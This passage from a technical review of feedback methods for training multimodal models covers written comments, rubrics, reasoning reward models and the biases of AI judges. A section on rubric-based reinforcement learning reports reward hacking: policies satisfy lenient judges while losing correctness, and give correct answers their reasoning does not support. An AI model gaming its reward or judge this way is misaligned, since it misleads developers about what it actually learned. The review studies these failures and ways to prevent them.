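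Surprisingly, these noisy pairs worked better than the dataset's own labels. By the earlier calculation, a text annotator is right about 84% of the time. Matching the precision of that annotator's labels would take about 19 times as many labels that are right 57.8% of the time. Either the AI judges missed many real improvements, or the content of a pair matters more here than the accuracy of its label.

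Ji and colleagues also trained feedback models with 25%, 50% and 75% as many comments as there were binary labels. They still generated the full number of pairs, and DPO on those pairs beat DPO on pairs with only binary labels. Using a quarter as many comments saves annotation time only if writing a comment takes less than four times as long as choosing a winner.

### How small gains produce a large ratio

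Ji and colleagues summarise these results as an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF. They don't explain how they calculated the average, and the obvious method doesn't reproduce it.

That method divides the gain from comment-based pairs by the gain from plain pairs in each comparison. The ratio makes no sense for the three comparisons in which plain pairs lowered the score. On LLaVA-Bench with DPO, for example, it would be 7.33 divided by −1.83, or about −4. The other 15 ratios have a mean of 3.66 and a median of 1.96.

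Two of the 15 ratios account for half of their total, mainly because plain DPO achieved almost nothing in those two cases. The ratio for Video-ChatGPT with DPO was 14.0, from a gain of 0.28 compared with 0.02 for plain DPO. The ratio for MIA-Bench with DPO on LLaVA-13B was 13.4, from a gain of 5.09 compared with 0.38. With PPO, LLaVA-13B's ratio on MIA-Bench was only 1.6.

Rounding makes such ratios even less reliable. The Video-ChatGPT scores have two decimal places, so the true ratio behind the 14.0 could be from about 9 to 28. If plain DPO had gained 0.01 instead of 0.02, that ratio would double, and the mean of all 15 would rise from 3.66 to 4.60. In PPO's row for the same benchmark, gains of 0.01 and 0.04 give a ratio of 4, although a user would not notice either gain.

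The median is a better guide and suggests that comment-based pairs typically doubled the gain. For any one application, the difference in points is more useful than either average.

### What else differed between the pairs

Comment-based pairs consist entirely of on-policy responses (those sampled from the model being trained), while the dataset's own pairs often include responses from other models. For questions about images, Ji and colleagues collected responses from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2-Vision-11B, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, but not from LLaVA-1.5-13B, one of the two models they trained on that task. For video and audio questions, they mixed responses from Gemini 1.5 Pro with those of the trained model.

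This difference could explain much of the advantage. If GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and Llama the rejected one, DPO adjusts the probabilities of two answers that LLaVA might never have written. A pair made from LLaVA's own answer and a revision of it addresses a mistake that LLaVA makes. Training LLaVA on fresh pairs of its own answers might have helped even without written comments.

On-policy responses are probably not the whole explanation. The task with combined text and images provides a cleaner comparison, because Chameleon-7B wrote all of the original responses too. Comment-based pairs still did better there, by 0.05 points with DPO and 0.43 with PPO. The PPO results on the other tasks add a little evidence, because PPO trains the policy on its own new responses in either case and only the reward model's training pairs differ. However, one small benchmark is not enough to determine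 how much on-policy responses contribute.

A stronger test would use the reward model trained on the plain labels to rank pairs of new responses from the policy, then train the policy on those rankings with DPO. This would supply on-policy pairs without comments or further annotation. If this method performed as well as learning from language feedback, the comments would not be the reason for the gains.

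The use of AI judges is another concern. GPT-4 scored InterleavedBench and AIR-Bench, GPT-3.5 scored Video-ChatGPT, and models trained to predict human preferences scored the generated images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judges in the feedback model test, had also helped annotate the dataset. They may score a response revised using feedback like theirs higher than people would.

The trained models are also old, with LLaVA-1.5 dating from 2023 and the others from 2024. Newer models may write useful comments without special training, and may make fewer mistakes that a short comment can fix. Ji and colleagues suggest that their method works better on stronger models, based on LLaVA-13B improving more than LLaVA-7B. The 13B model's total gain was larger in three of four comparisons, but the method's advantage over plain pairs was larger for the 13B model in only two.

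### Putting the comment in the prompt

A model can also train on comments directly. In Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, the method is called ALT. It teaches a model which responses go with which comments, and then asks for the kind of response that earns a good comment. Each round has three steps:

1. The model generates several responses to each prompt.
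2. A feedback provider attaches a comment $f$ to each response.
3. The model trains to produce the response from the prompt and its comment together, with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,f)\big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for response $y$. Optional terms keep the model close to its starting point and its responses varied.

In later rounds and when the model is in use, developers put a desirable comment, such as "nontoxic", in the prompt. Bad responses are also useful for training, because the model learns to associate them with bad comments. This stage requires no reward or preference pair.

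Lloret and colleagues first tested ALT on reducing toxic text from GPT-2. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.527 before training, 0.218 with PPO and 0.082 with ALT, which is 62% lower than with PPO. However, the PPO figure came from an earlier version of the scoring service. When the team rescored Quark, a competing method, its result fell from 0.196 to 0.148. If PPO's score fell in the same proportion, ALT's would be about 50% lower than PPO's.

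On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's half the time. ALT used 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO. But ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt, about 1.8 million in all, so it didn't necessarily use less computing time.

In both tests, a program produced the comments by sorting automatic scores into five groups and giving each group a phrase, from "Excellent" to "Horrible" for the summaries. Such a phrase contains no more information than the score it came from. Quark used the same groups but marked them with new symbols, and won only 36% of the time against PPO. ALT's advantage over Quark therefore shows that a language model learns more easily from familiar words than from new symbols, but not that explaining a judgement helps.

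When the team replaced the five phrases with free-form comments from GPT-3.5, the summaries were no better than before training and won 33% of the time against PPO. Lloret and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, but was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list. In a dialogue test with four options, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful", harmful responses fell by half. All of these tests used text.

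### Training the first answer on the second

Comments can help a model improve an answer, but users usually want a good answer the first time. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a prompt, receives a comment and answers again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers mostly improved the second, so the team developed two ways to transfer the improvement to the first.

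In self-distillation, the model trains to produce its second answer, $y_1$, from the original prompt alone. The training update is proportional to

$$\big(R(x,y_1) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward of the first answers, and the last factor is the change in parameters that makes $y_1$ more likely. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, so $b = 0.25$. A correct second answer then gets a weight of 0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25. GRPO would normally subtract the average of the second answers instead. With that baseline, if the comments led to all eight second answers being correct, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the improvement.

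In feedback prediction, the model learns to write the comment that its own first answer received, in addition to the usual reinforcement learning. The extra loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y_0)$, is the same kind that Ji and colleagues use for their feedback model, but here the policy itself learns from it. This is useful on difficult tasks. If only one answer in 1,000 is correct, rewards are almost always zero, but each of the 999 failures can have a comment explaining what went wrong.

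The table shows the quality of first answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The first three tests are logic and search puzzles.

| Test | Before | GRPO on first answers | GRPO on both answers | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
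| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench stories, 1 to 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on two puzzles and on stories, but only 2 to 4 points on the mathematics test. When Song and colleagues replaced each comment with only a note of whether the answer was correct, self-distillation worked less well on both tasks they tried. The wording of the comments therefore contributed more than a correct-or-incorrect label. Some of that benefit may have come from the knowledge of a much stronger model, since the comments came from Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters as the learner.

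Comments can also help when every answer in a group fails. If all eight answers get a reward of zero, GRPO has no signal to learn from. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy called GOLF. It combines all the failed answers and their comments into one prompt, from which the policy generates a new group of answers. If the original group has no success but the new one does, a successful new answer replaces a random failure in the original group. With one success among eight, the average reward is 0.125. Subtracting it from each reward gives the success a weight of 0.875 and each failure a weight of −0.125.

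GOLF also trains the policy to revise answers, which should improve later revisions. Using the failed answers together lets the policy combine an idea from one with a calculation from another. On open-ended tasks, removing the other attempts from the prompt lowered performance by 12.2%, and removing the written comments lowered it by 18.9%. On mathematics, the other attempts mattered slightly more than the comments (6.6% against 4.9%). The policy's own failed answers therefore provided some of the useful feedback without a critic.

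Huang and colleagues report that GOLF averaged 50.2 on open-ended tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40.9 for *Critique-GRPO* (2025), an earlier method that revises answers with comments but doesn't combine several attempts. One of the scores behind that lead is doubtful, because the results table lists a length-adjusted win rate of 69.67% on AlpacaEval, but the text reports a 12.7% gain over a baseline of 43.19%, which would be about 48.7%. With that figure, the lead would shrink from 9.3 to 5.8 points. On Qwen3-8B, GOLF led the best alternative by only 2.2 points, 69.3 to 67.1.

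GOLF matched ordinary GRPO's final AlpacaEval score in fewer than half as many training steps, but each step takes more computation because the policy has to generate a second group of answers. These papers report no multimodal results for GOLF or for Song and colleagues' methods.

### Comments on generated images

Image generators can learn from comments without preference pairs or rewards. In Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, an AI critic examines an image, identifies what is wrong and rewrites the prompt to address it. A slowly updated copy of the generator, the teacher, sees the rewritten prompt $x'$. The generator itself, the student, sees only the original prompt $x$. At each denoising step, training brings the student's prediction closer to the teacher's:

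$$\big\|v_\theta(s,x) - v_{\bar\theta}(s,x')\big\|^2$$

Here $s$ is the partly denoised image, and $v_\theta$ and $v_{\bar\theta}$ are the student's and teacher's predictions of how to continue from it. The comment therefore guides the student at every denoising step, whereas a preference pair would give only one judgment of the finished image.

Wu and colleagues tested this with the image generator Qwen-Image-2512. GenEval and GenEval2 check whether images contain the requested objects, numbers and attributes. The last column shows how accurately the model renders text in images.

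| Critic | GenEval, 0 to 1 | GenEval2, 0 to 100 | Text in images, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.747 | 32.58 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | 0.808 | 32.37 | 0.761 |
| Qwen, with rewritten prompts checked | 0.818 | 35.07 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.882 | 35.53 | 0.775 |

The team checked each rewritten prompt by generating a new image with it, and kept the prompt only if the critic accepted the image. This check turned small losses on two tests into gains. Learning from language feedback could use the same check, since many of its regenerated responses are no better than the originals. The stronger critic helped most on GenEval. On prompts that the generator already handled well, training lowered average scores by 1 to 4 points out of 100.

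When a critic rewrites a prompt to correct it, the new prompt contains more than the correction. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical critic expanded prompts of about 10 words to between 22 and 25, and added unrequested scenery or lighting in 59% to 74% of cases. For "four brown monkeys", the critic corrected the number but also added a mossy log and sunset light. A generator trained on such prompts can learn to produce the sunset more readily than the correct number of monkeys.

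Li and colleagues remove the critic's additions by comparing two prompts that share them. The critic writes a description with a blank in it. One version fills the blank with the correction ("four") and the other with the observed mistake ("three"). The target for the student's prediction is then

$$v(x) + \lambda\,w(\sigma)\,\big[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\big]$$

where $v(x)$ is the teacher's prediction for the user's prompt, $r$ is the corrected description and $\tilde r$ the mistaken one. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $w(\sigma) = 2\sigma$ gives it more weight when the noise level $\sigma$ is high, because that is when an image's layout takes shape. The mossy log is in both descriptions, so its effect largely cancels.

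To test this, the team instructed the critic to add sunset light to every rewritten prompt. The table shows results with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator and a fixed teacher. The GenEval2 scores come from training with the normal critic.

| Training | GenEval2 score | Images with a sunset, after training with the sunset critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| Match the critic's full prompt | 21.4 | 82.1% |
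| Contrast the critic's full prompt with a short description of the failed image | 25.4 | 81.9% |
| Contrast two versions of the critic's description | 25.4 | 2.2% |

The two contrasts improved accuracy equally, but only the matched descriptions prevented the sunsets. Updating the teacher during training and making some other changes raised the score to 30.7. Learning from language feedback may have a similar weakness. If comments on images often recommend warmer light, the regenerated images will tend to have warmer light, and DPO will reward that light along with the intended corrections.

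Li and colleagues also compared comments with a numerical reward from the same critic. In a larger test on Qwen-Image-2512, the reward was the share of the prompt's requirements that an image met. Training with comments raised the model's score from 31.8 to 49.0, while training with the reward lowered it to 27.4. The reward method had only one image per prompt, and such methods usually need several to compare. When it had four, the gap between the two methods narrowed from 21.6 points to 11.0. This is good evidence that a comment can teach an image generator more than a numerical reward, at least when the critic can name one specific mistake.

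Comments also help models that draw with code. *IntroSVG* (2026) describes a vision-language model that learns to criticise and correct vector drawings. In the correction examples, the model receives the prompt, a failed drawing and a critique, and learns to produce a good reference drawing. Training ends with DPO, so this method also uses binary pairs.

### When comments fail

A wrong comment can make a good response worse. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that models trained to follow comments may also follow incorrect ones. If the feedback model misreads the medicine label and advises changing "5 mg" to "50 mg", a policy that follows this advice produces a dangerous answer, and training on the original and revised answers as a preference pair then teaches the policy to prefer the dangerous one.

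Occasional mistakes in a critic's comments may do little harm if they are unrelated to each other, because they push the model in different directions and partly cancel. When Li and colleagues replaced a quarter of the critic's comments with comments on other prompts, their method's GenEval2 score fell only from 30.9 to 30.4. With half replaced, it was 28.4, still far above the starting score of 19.6. The sunset critic did much more damage to the methods that copied its full prompts, because it pushed every image the same way. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about a critic's consistent biases than about its overall error rate.

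A written comment helps only if it identifies something the policy can change. A vague comment can be accurate but useless. The least detailed critiques in *Critique-GRPO* contain only the statement that a solution is incorrect, which is one bit of information. A comment such as "Make the video better" provides even less.

The policy must also be able to make the change a comment asks for. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to revise its answers to questions in fields such as law and biology, using an explicit checklist. 31.8% of the revised answers met every item. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 42.8%, and GOLF, which includes practice at revising, raised it to 57.1%. On the law questions, ordinary GRPO lowered the success rate from 49.3% to 45.1%, so training only for good first answers can weaken a model's ability to use advice. A video generator that can't draw a ball leaving a dog's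 mouth will likewise gain little from the comment "add the drop", because its second video will fail in the same way as the first and the pair will contain no useful difference.

Comments usually take more work than labels, and Lloret and colleagues acknowledge that they may be harder to collect than binary comparisons. To comment on a video, the annotator has to watch the clip, identify the fault and describe a remedy. Generating a comment and a second response also adds computing time during training, but not when the finished model is in use.

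Most of these experiments avoided the cost of human comments by using AI critics:

| Method | Who wrote the comments | What the policy trains on | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | People and AI models, then a feedback model | Preference pairs, or a reward learned from them | Questions about images, video and audio; generated images, with and without text |
| Lloret and colleagues | Automatic scores turned into phrases, or GPT-3.5 | Responses with comments in the prompt | Text |
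| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Rewards, plus second answers or the comments themselves | Text |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B on open-ended tasks; correct answers or automatic checks elsewhere | Rewards, with some revised answers | Text |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen or GPT-5.6-Luna | The teacher's denoising steps | Generated images |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | Differences between the teacher's denoising steps | Generated images |

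The case for paying people to write comments rests mainly on Ji and colleagues' results, which come from a dataset that mixes human and AI comments. A direct test would train one feedback model on human comments and another on AI comments, then have people judge the resulting responses. Human comments seem most likely to be worth their cost for problems that AI critics don't detect reliably, such as a brief flicker in a video or an unpleasant change in a sound.

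## Stated criteria and reward models that give reasons

Annotators may give conflicting labels because nobody told them what "better" means. In an example from *Omni-Reward*, the benchmark in which annotators judge each pair by a written criterion, a user asks which techniques a painting uses to convey emotion. One answer describes short, swirling brushstrokes and contrasts of blue and yellow, and the other compares the painting to a restless dream. The first is better as art-historical analysis, and the second as commentary for a public exhibition. Without a criterion, annotators have to guess which purpose the developer has in mind.

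Developers can remove this ambiguity by adding the criterion $c$ to the reward model's input:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x,y_1) - r(c,x,y_2)\big)$$

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the first of two answers when the criterion is art history, and 10% prefer it when the criterion is public appeal. If the two criteria are equally common and the reward model isn't given the criterion, each answer wins half the time and both get the same score. A reward model that is given the criterion can score the first answer 2.2 points higher than the second for art history and 2.2 points lower for public appeal.

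A stated criterion changes the question put to the annotator, but the answer is still a binary label or a tie. With dimension scores, annotators also judge qualities separately, but the list of qualities is fixed, whereas a criterion can apply to a single prompt.

### What training on criteria adds

The benchmark has 3,725 pairs from nine tasks, which cover text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They discarded 23% of the original items because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because their labels conflicted. Writing a usable criterion was therefore a bigger obstacle than agreeing on a label, though the students sometimes disagreed even when the criterion was usable.

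The team also trained reward models on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with criteria. GPT-4o wrote these criteria to favour one response or the other, and three other AI models checked the labels. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark:

| Reward model | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, before training | 62.18% | 46.67% |
| The same, Bradley–Terry training on ordinary pairs only | 65.90% | 58.67% |
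| The same, Bradley–Terry training on all pairs | 73.68% | 65.36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 67.39% | 55.77% |
| The same, trained to write reasons on 10,000 pairs | 69.71% | 60.18% |

Adding the pairs with criteria raised accuracy by about 7 points. Some of this gain may come from the extra data, since these pairs made up a fifth of the training set. Without ties, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 85.8% on text answers but fell from 68.0% to 67.1% on generated images, even though 17,000 of the training criteria were about images.

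The version that writes reasons used only 3% of the data, started from a different model and can't judge audio. On the seven tasks that both versions cover, it scored 69.7% without ties, compared with 74.5% for the Bradley–Terry version. The comparison doesn't show whether writing reasons helps, because the two versions differ in too many other ways.

Judges don't always apply the criterion they are given. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first chose between responses without a criterion. When the criterion called for the opposite choice, accuracy was 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude.

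### A rubric for every image

One criterion covers only part of what makes a response good, so some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu and colleagues describe a method called rDPO that uses a new rubric for each image and instruction:

1. Several leading AI models independently write criteria, which a further prompt merges into one rubric. "Essential" criteria cover what the user asked for, and "additional" ones cover useful facts or intermediate steps. Each criterion has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3.
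2. The policy produces 32 responses, and an AI judge gives each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The judge does this three times, and the median counts.
3. The response's reward is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k s_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the response's score on it.
4. Two responses form a preference pair if their rewards differ by at least 5 points and they pass a test on the essential criteria. The chosen response may fall short on at most one of these, and only partly. The rejected response must fail one completely or fall partly short on two.
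5. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO.

Without the test on essential criteria, extra details can outweigh a serious error. Suppose a rubric for the photo of the medicine label gives 3 points for the correct dose, 2 for the medicine's name, 2 for how often to take it and 1 for the expiry date. A response that gets the dose wrong but the other three details right scores 5 points, while a response with only the correct dose scores 3. The test prevents the response with the wrong dose from being the chosen response. When Yu and colleagues removed the test, the policy's average score on their own benchmark fell from 61.0 to 58.4.

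Rubrics also improved the judge. Without any training, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average accuracy on five sets of preference pairs rose from 71.7% with a plain prompt to 74.8% with rubrics, close to GPT-5.4's 74.9%. Asking Qwen to reason step by step without a rubric lowered its average accuracy to 69.2%. On one of the five sets, however, rubrics lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 69.1%. Some of the average gain may come from the models that wrote the rubrics, because their reference answers give the judge information about what the image shows.

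To test the effect on a policy, the team trained the same model on questions about diagrams, charts and other images. Its average score was 81.1 before training. DPO lowered the score to 75.8 when pairs were selected only by whether the final answer was correct, and raised it to 82.7 when pairs were selected by rubric. Most of the 6.9-point difference between the two methods therefore comes from the drop under correctness-only selection, since rubric selection improved on the original score by only 1.6 points.

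Like dimension scores, the scores on individual criteria determine only which pairs enter DPO training. Yu and colleagues suggest using them directly as rewards in GRPO in future work.

### Training a judge to write reasons

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict of A or B. Developers can train it on ordinary preference labels with GRPO. The model writes several assessments of the same pair, and each one gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Sound and unsound reasons for the right verdict get the same reward, because the label contains no reasons.

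This training needs many labels, and multimodal labels are scarce. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, therefore start with text and move to images in three stages:

1. The model learns the format from 40,000 text examples with written reasons, then trains with GRPO on 400,000 text preference pairs.
2. It trains on 20,000 multimodal pairs in which captions written by GPT-5 replace the images and videos. It then learns to write the caption itself, followed by the same assessment, when it sees the actual image or video.
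3. It trains with GRPO on 20,000 multimodal pairs with the original images and videos.

The table compares the result with two reward models that started from the same model, InternVL3.5-8B, and trained only on the multimodal pairs:

| Test | Bradley–Terry | Writes reasons | Writes reasons, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, answers about images | 64.3% | 66.6% | 75.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, answers about images | 74.9% | 76.2% | 80.5% |
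| GenAI-Bench, generated images | 72.3% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| ShareGPTVideo, answers about videos | 74.5% | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| GenAI-Bench, generated videos | 70.3% | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, generated videos | 76.4% | 78.2% | 80.1% |

Writing reasons by itself made little difference. It helped on four tests and hurt on two, and with a 4-billion-parameter model it lowered the average on every group of tests. *Omni-Reward* reports a similar result for judges without special training. With ties included, writing an assessment first raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 40.9% to 49.6% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's from 66.4% to 64.1%.

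Removing the text stage lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench the most, from 75.9% to 68.8%. Removing the last stage, which used the original images, lowered it only to 72.6%. Text preferences are thus an inexpensive way to improve a multimodal judge, but they may not make it better at checking images. About two thirds of the gain on VL-RewardBench came from general questions, where accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4%. On questions about hallucination, it rose only from 74.5% to 78.2%.

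### Judges that misread or ignore the image

A judge can do well on such benchmarks without using the image much. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the images from two benchmarks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one and from 61.1% to 57.9% on the other.

The judges tended to choose whichever answer contained more information. In one example, a user asks for a park's name, which doesn't appear in the photo. One answer points this out, and the other invents a name and claims that it is carved on a bench. The judge picked the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, recognised that the photo didn't show the park's name.

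Zou and colleagues then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer. When they hadn't, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 40.6 points lower. Answer length explains part of this, but when the two answers were equally long, the gaps were still 44.6 and 33.7 points. The problem is hard to see in the original benchmark because the less informative answer is better in only 32% of its pairs. The judges' accuracy was barely better than guessing, around 55%, when there were equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

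Judging prompts may encourage this, because they often ask for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, and only accuracy has to be checked against the image. Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct both answers using the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version, which improved its accuracy by up to 9.8%.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) argues that tests that remove the image do not separate a judge's reaction to a missing image from its reaction to what an image shows. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* by keeping the image and changing the response. They took correct responses and altered a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct response in 30.5%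 of cases. In more than half of those failures, it could identify the detail correctly when asked about it directly, but still accepted the response's false claim.

Park and colleagues trained a judge to rank a correct response first, one with a visual error second, and one with both a visual error and bad reasoning last. They introduced the errors themselves, so they knew the right order without asking annotators. The judge's error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. The test used the same kind of altered responses as the training, so the improvement may be smaller for mistakes that models make naturally.

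Prompts can help too. In *MJ1*, having the judge list what it saw before assessing the responses raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 points on multimodal reasoning. *MJ1* also reports that the model picked the first response about twice as often as the second during training, although each was equally likely to be better. The researchers added a reward for verdicts that don't depend on the order of the responses.

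Although these improvements are available, leading models still score 10 to 25 points below humans as judges on the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, according to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*.

### Good explanations for bad verdicts and bad explanations for good ones

A detailed explanation can make a wrong verdict look credible to a developer who reads nothing else. For one pair of videos in *Omni-Reward*, the prompt asked for a happy dog playing with a ball, and the criterion was that the ball be clearly visible and move realistically. People preferred the second video, but GPT-4o chose the first, with the explanation that no frame of the second contained a ball.

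A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split annotators' written reasons into separate points and counted how many a judge also found. In one text example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both agreed with the annotators that the second response was better. o3 found three of the annotators' four points, including that the first response was too long and left out the product's name. o3-mini found none of the four. It praised the second response for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", but didn't count the characters.

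The best of 19 models found only about 40% of the annotators' points. Some of the missing points may reflect differences in emphasis, since two people can prefer the same response for different valid reasons. But training on verdicts alone made the models' reasons match the annotators' less well, as one would expect if every correct verdict gets the same reward whatever reasons the model gives.

Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

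$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P(k)\,m_k$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of points the annotators made, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. If the annotators made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, a correct verdict scores $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If the third and fourth match instead, it scores 0.21. The score is therefore higher when the matching reasons come first, and a wrong verdict scores zero.

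With this reward, the judge found 37% of the annotators' points, compared with 25% after training on verdicts alone. Its accuracy was also 3 percentage points higher on one benchmark and 7 percentage points higher on another. This is good evidence that annotators' reasons can provide useful information that their labels don't, although all of these tests used text.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, try to get a similar benefit without reasons from humans. Their method checks whether a judge's explanation is valid and supports its verdict. When several explanations reach the same correct verdict, it makes preference pairs from the better and worse ones. The method raised the share of verdicts that were correct in both response orders by up to 14.8 points.

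### Satisfying the rubric and not the request

A policy can exploit a judge that applies a rubric too generously. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this on text-only medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with one AI judge and had three stronger models check that judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three rejected 39% of the medical criteria that it newly marked as satisfied early in training, and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

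In 36% of these errors, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. For the dog videos, a judge might give video B credit for "catches the ball and drops it in a bucket" because the dog catches the ball. Splitting this into two criteria should prevent the error, and Yu and colleagues write their rubrics this way.

A stronger judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves out something important. With the medical rubrics, the three models preferred the answers of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts, but without them they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.1 points on a scale of 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

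A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the false claims it might add. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. The judges without rubrics were also AI models, but a bias towards longer and more informative answers would have favoured the trained policy, so that bias can't explain their verdict.

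A rubric for describing a photo could fail in the same way. It can require the policy to mention the medicine bottle and the dose, but it can't list every object that isn't there, so the policy could describe a nonexistent glass of water without losing points. A criterion such as "mentions nothing that is absent from the photo" would catch this error only if the judge checked the photo.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training, in response to the policy's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each step, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. Dropping criteria makes a rubric harder to exploit but can't add any that were missing from it.

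### Answers that a program can check

Teaching a policy to give correct answers does not require preference labels or a reward model when a program can check each answer against a known one. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This works for multiple-choice questions, calculations, counts, values in a chart, and the dose on a medicine label.

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way on questions about images. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the model's written reasoning barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. In one example, the model derived −11 but gave 10 as its final answer and received the full reward.

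To fix this, Jia and colleagues had a language model rank the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning. If three responses are correct, the best gets a reward of 1.5, the middle one 1 and the worst 0.5, while wrong answers still get 0. This raised accuracy to 55.9% and the share of answers with consistent reasoning to 54.7%. Scoring each response separately helped less, giving 53.8% accuracy and 52.3% consistency. The ranking model receives only text, so it can detect contradictions in the reasoning but not a misread image.

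The training method matters even when answers can be checked. Yu and colleagues' policy got worse when they trained it with DPO on pairs selected by their final answers, possibly because the reasoning in the chosen responses was often no better than in the rejected ones.

No program can check which of two pieces of music is more pleasant or which caption for a harbour photo reads better. A developer training one model on several kinds of task can use an automatic check for the dose on the medicine label and preference labels for the wording of the caption. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give a correct dose relative to a better caption.

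## Direct tests of labels, scores and comments on the same data

Most comparisons between kinds of feedback change several things at once. When Ji and colleagues replaced plain pairs with comment-based ones, the responses changed too. Such differences can easily outweigh the effect of the format. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same multimodal model on eleven preference datasets in turn, using ordinary preference pairs and the same loss. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged from 35.9% to 78.7%. Even adding a second layer to the small network that turns the model's output into a reward raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.5%.

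A matched test keeps the prompts and responses the same and changes only what annotators record about them. Annotators also have to give each kind of feedback directly, because feedback converted from another kind can be worse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early experiments, Bradley–Terry models performed comparatively poorly when trained on preference pairs derived from scores.

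### Eight ways to train on the same text responses

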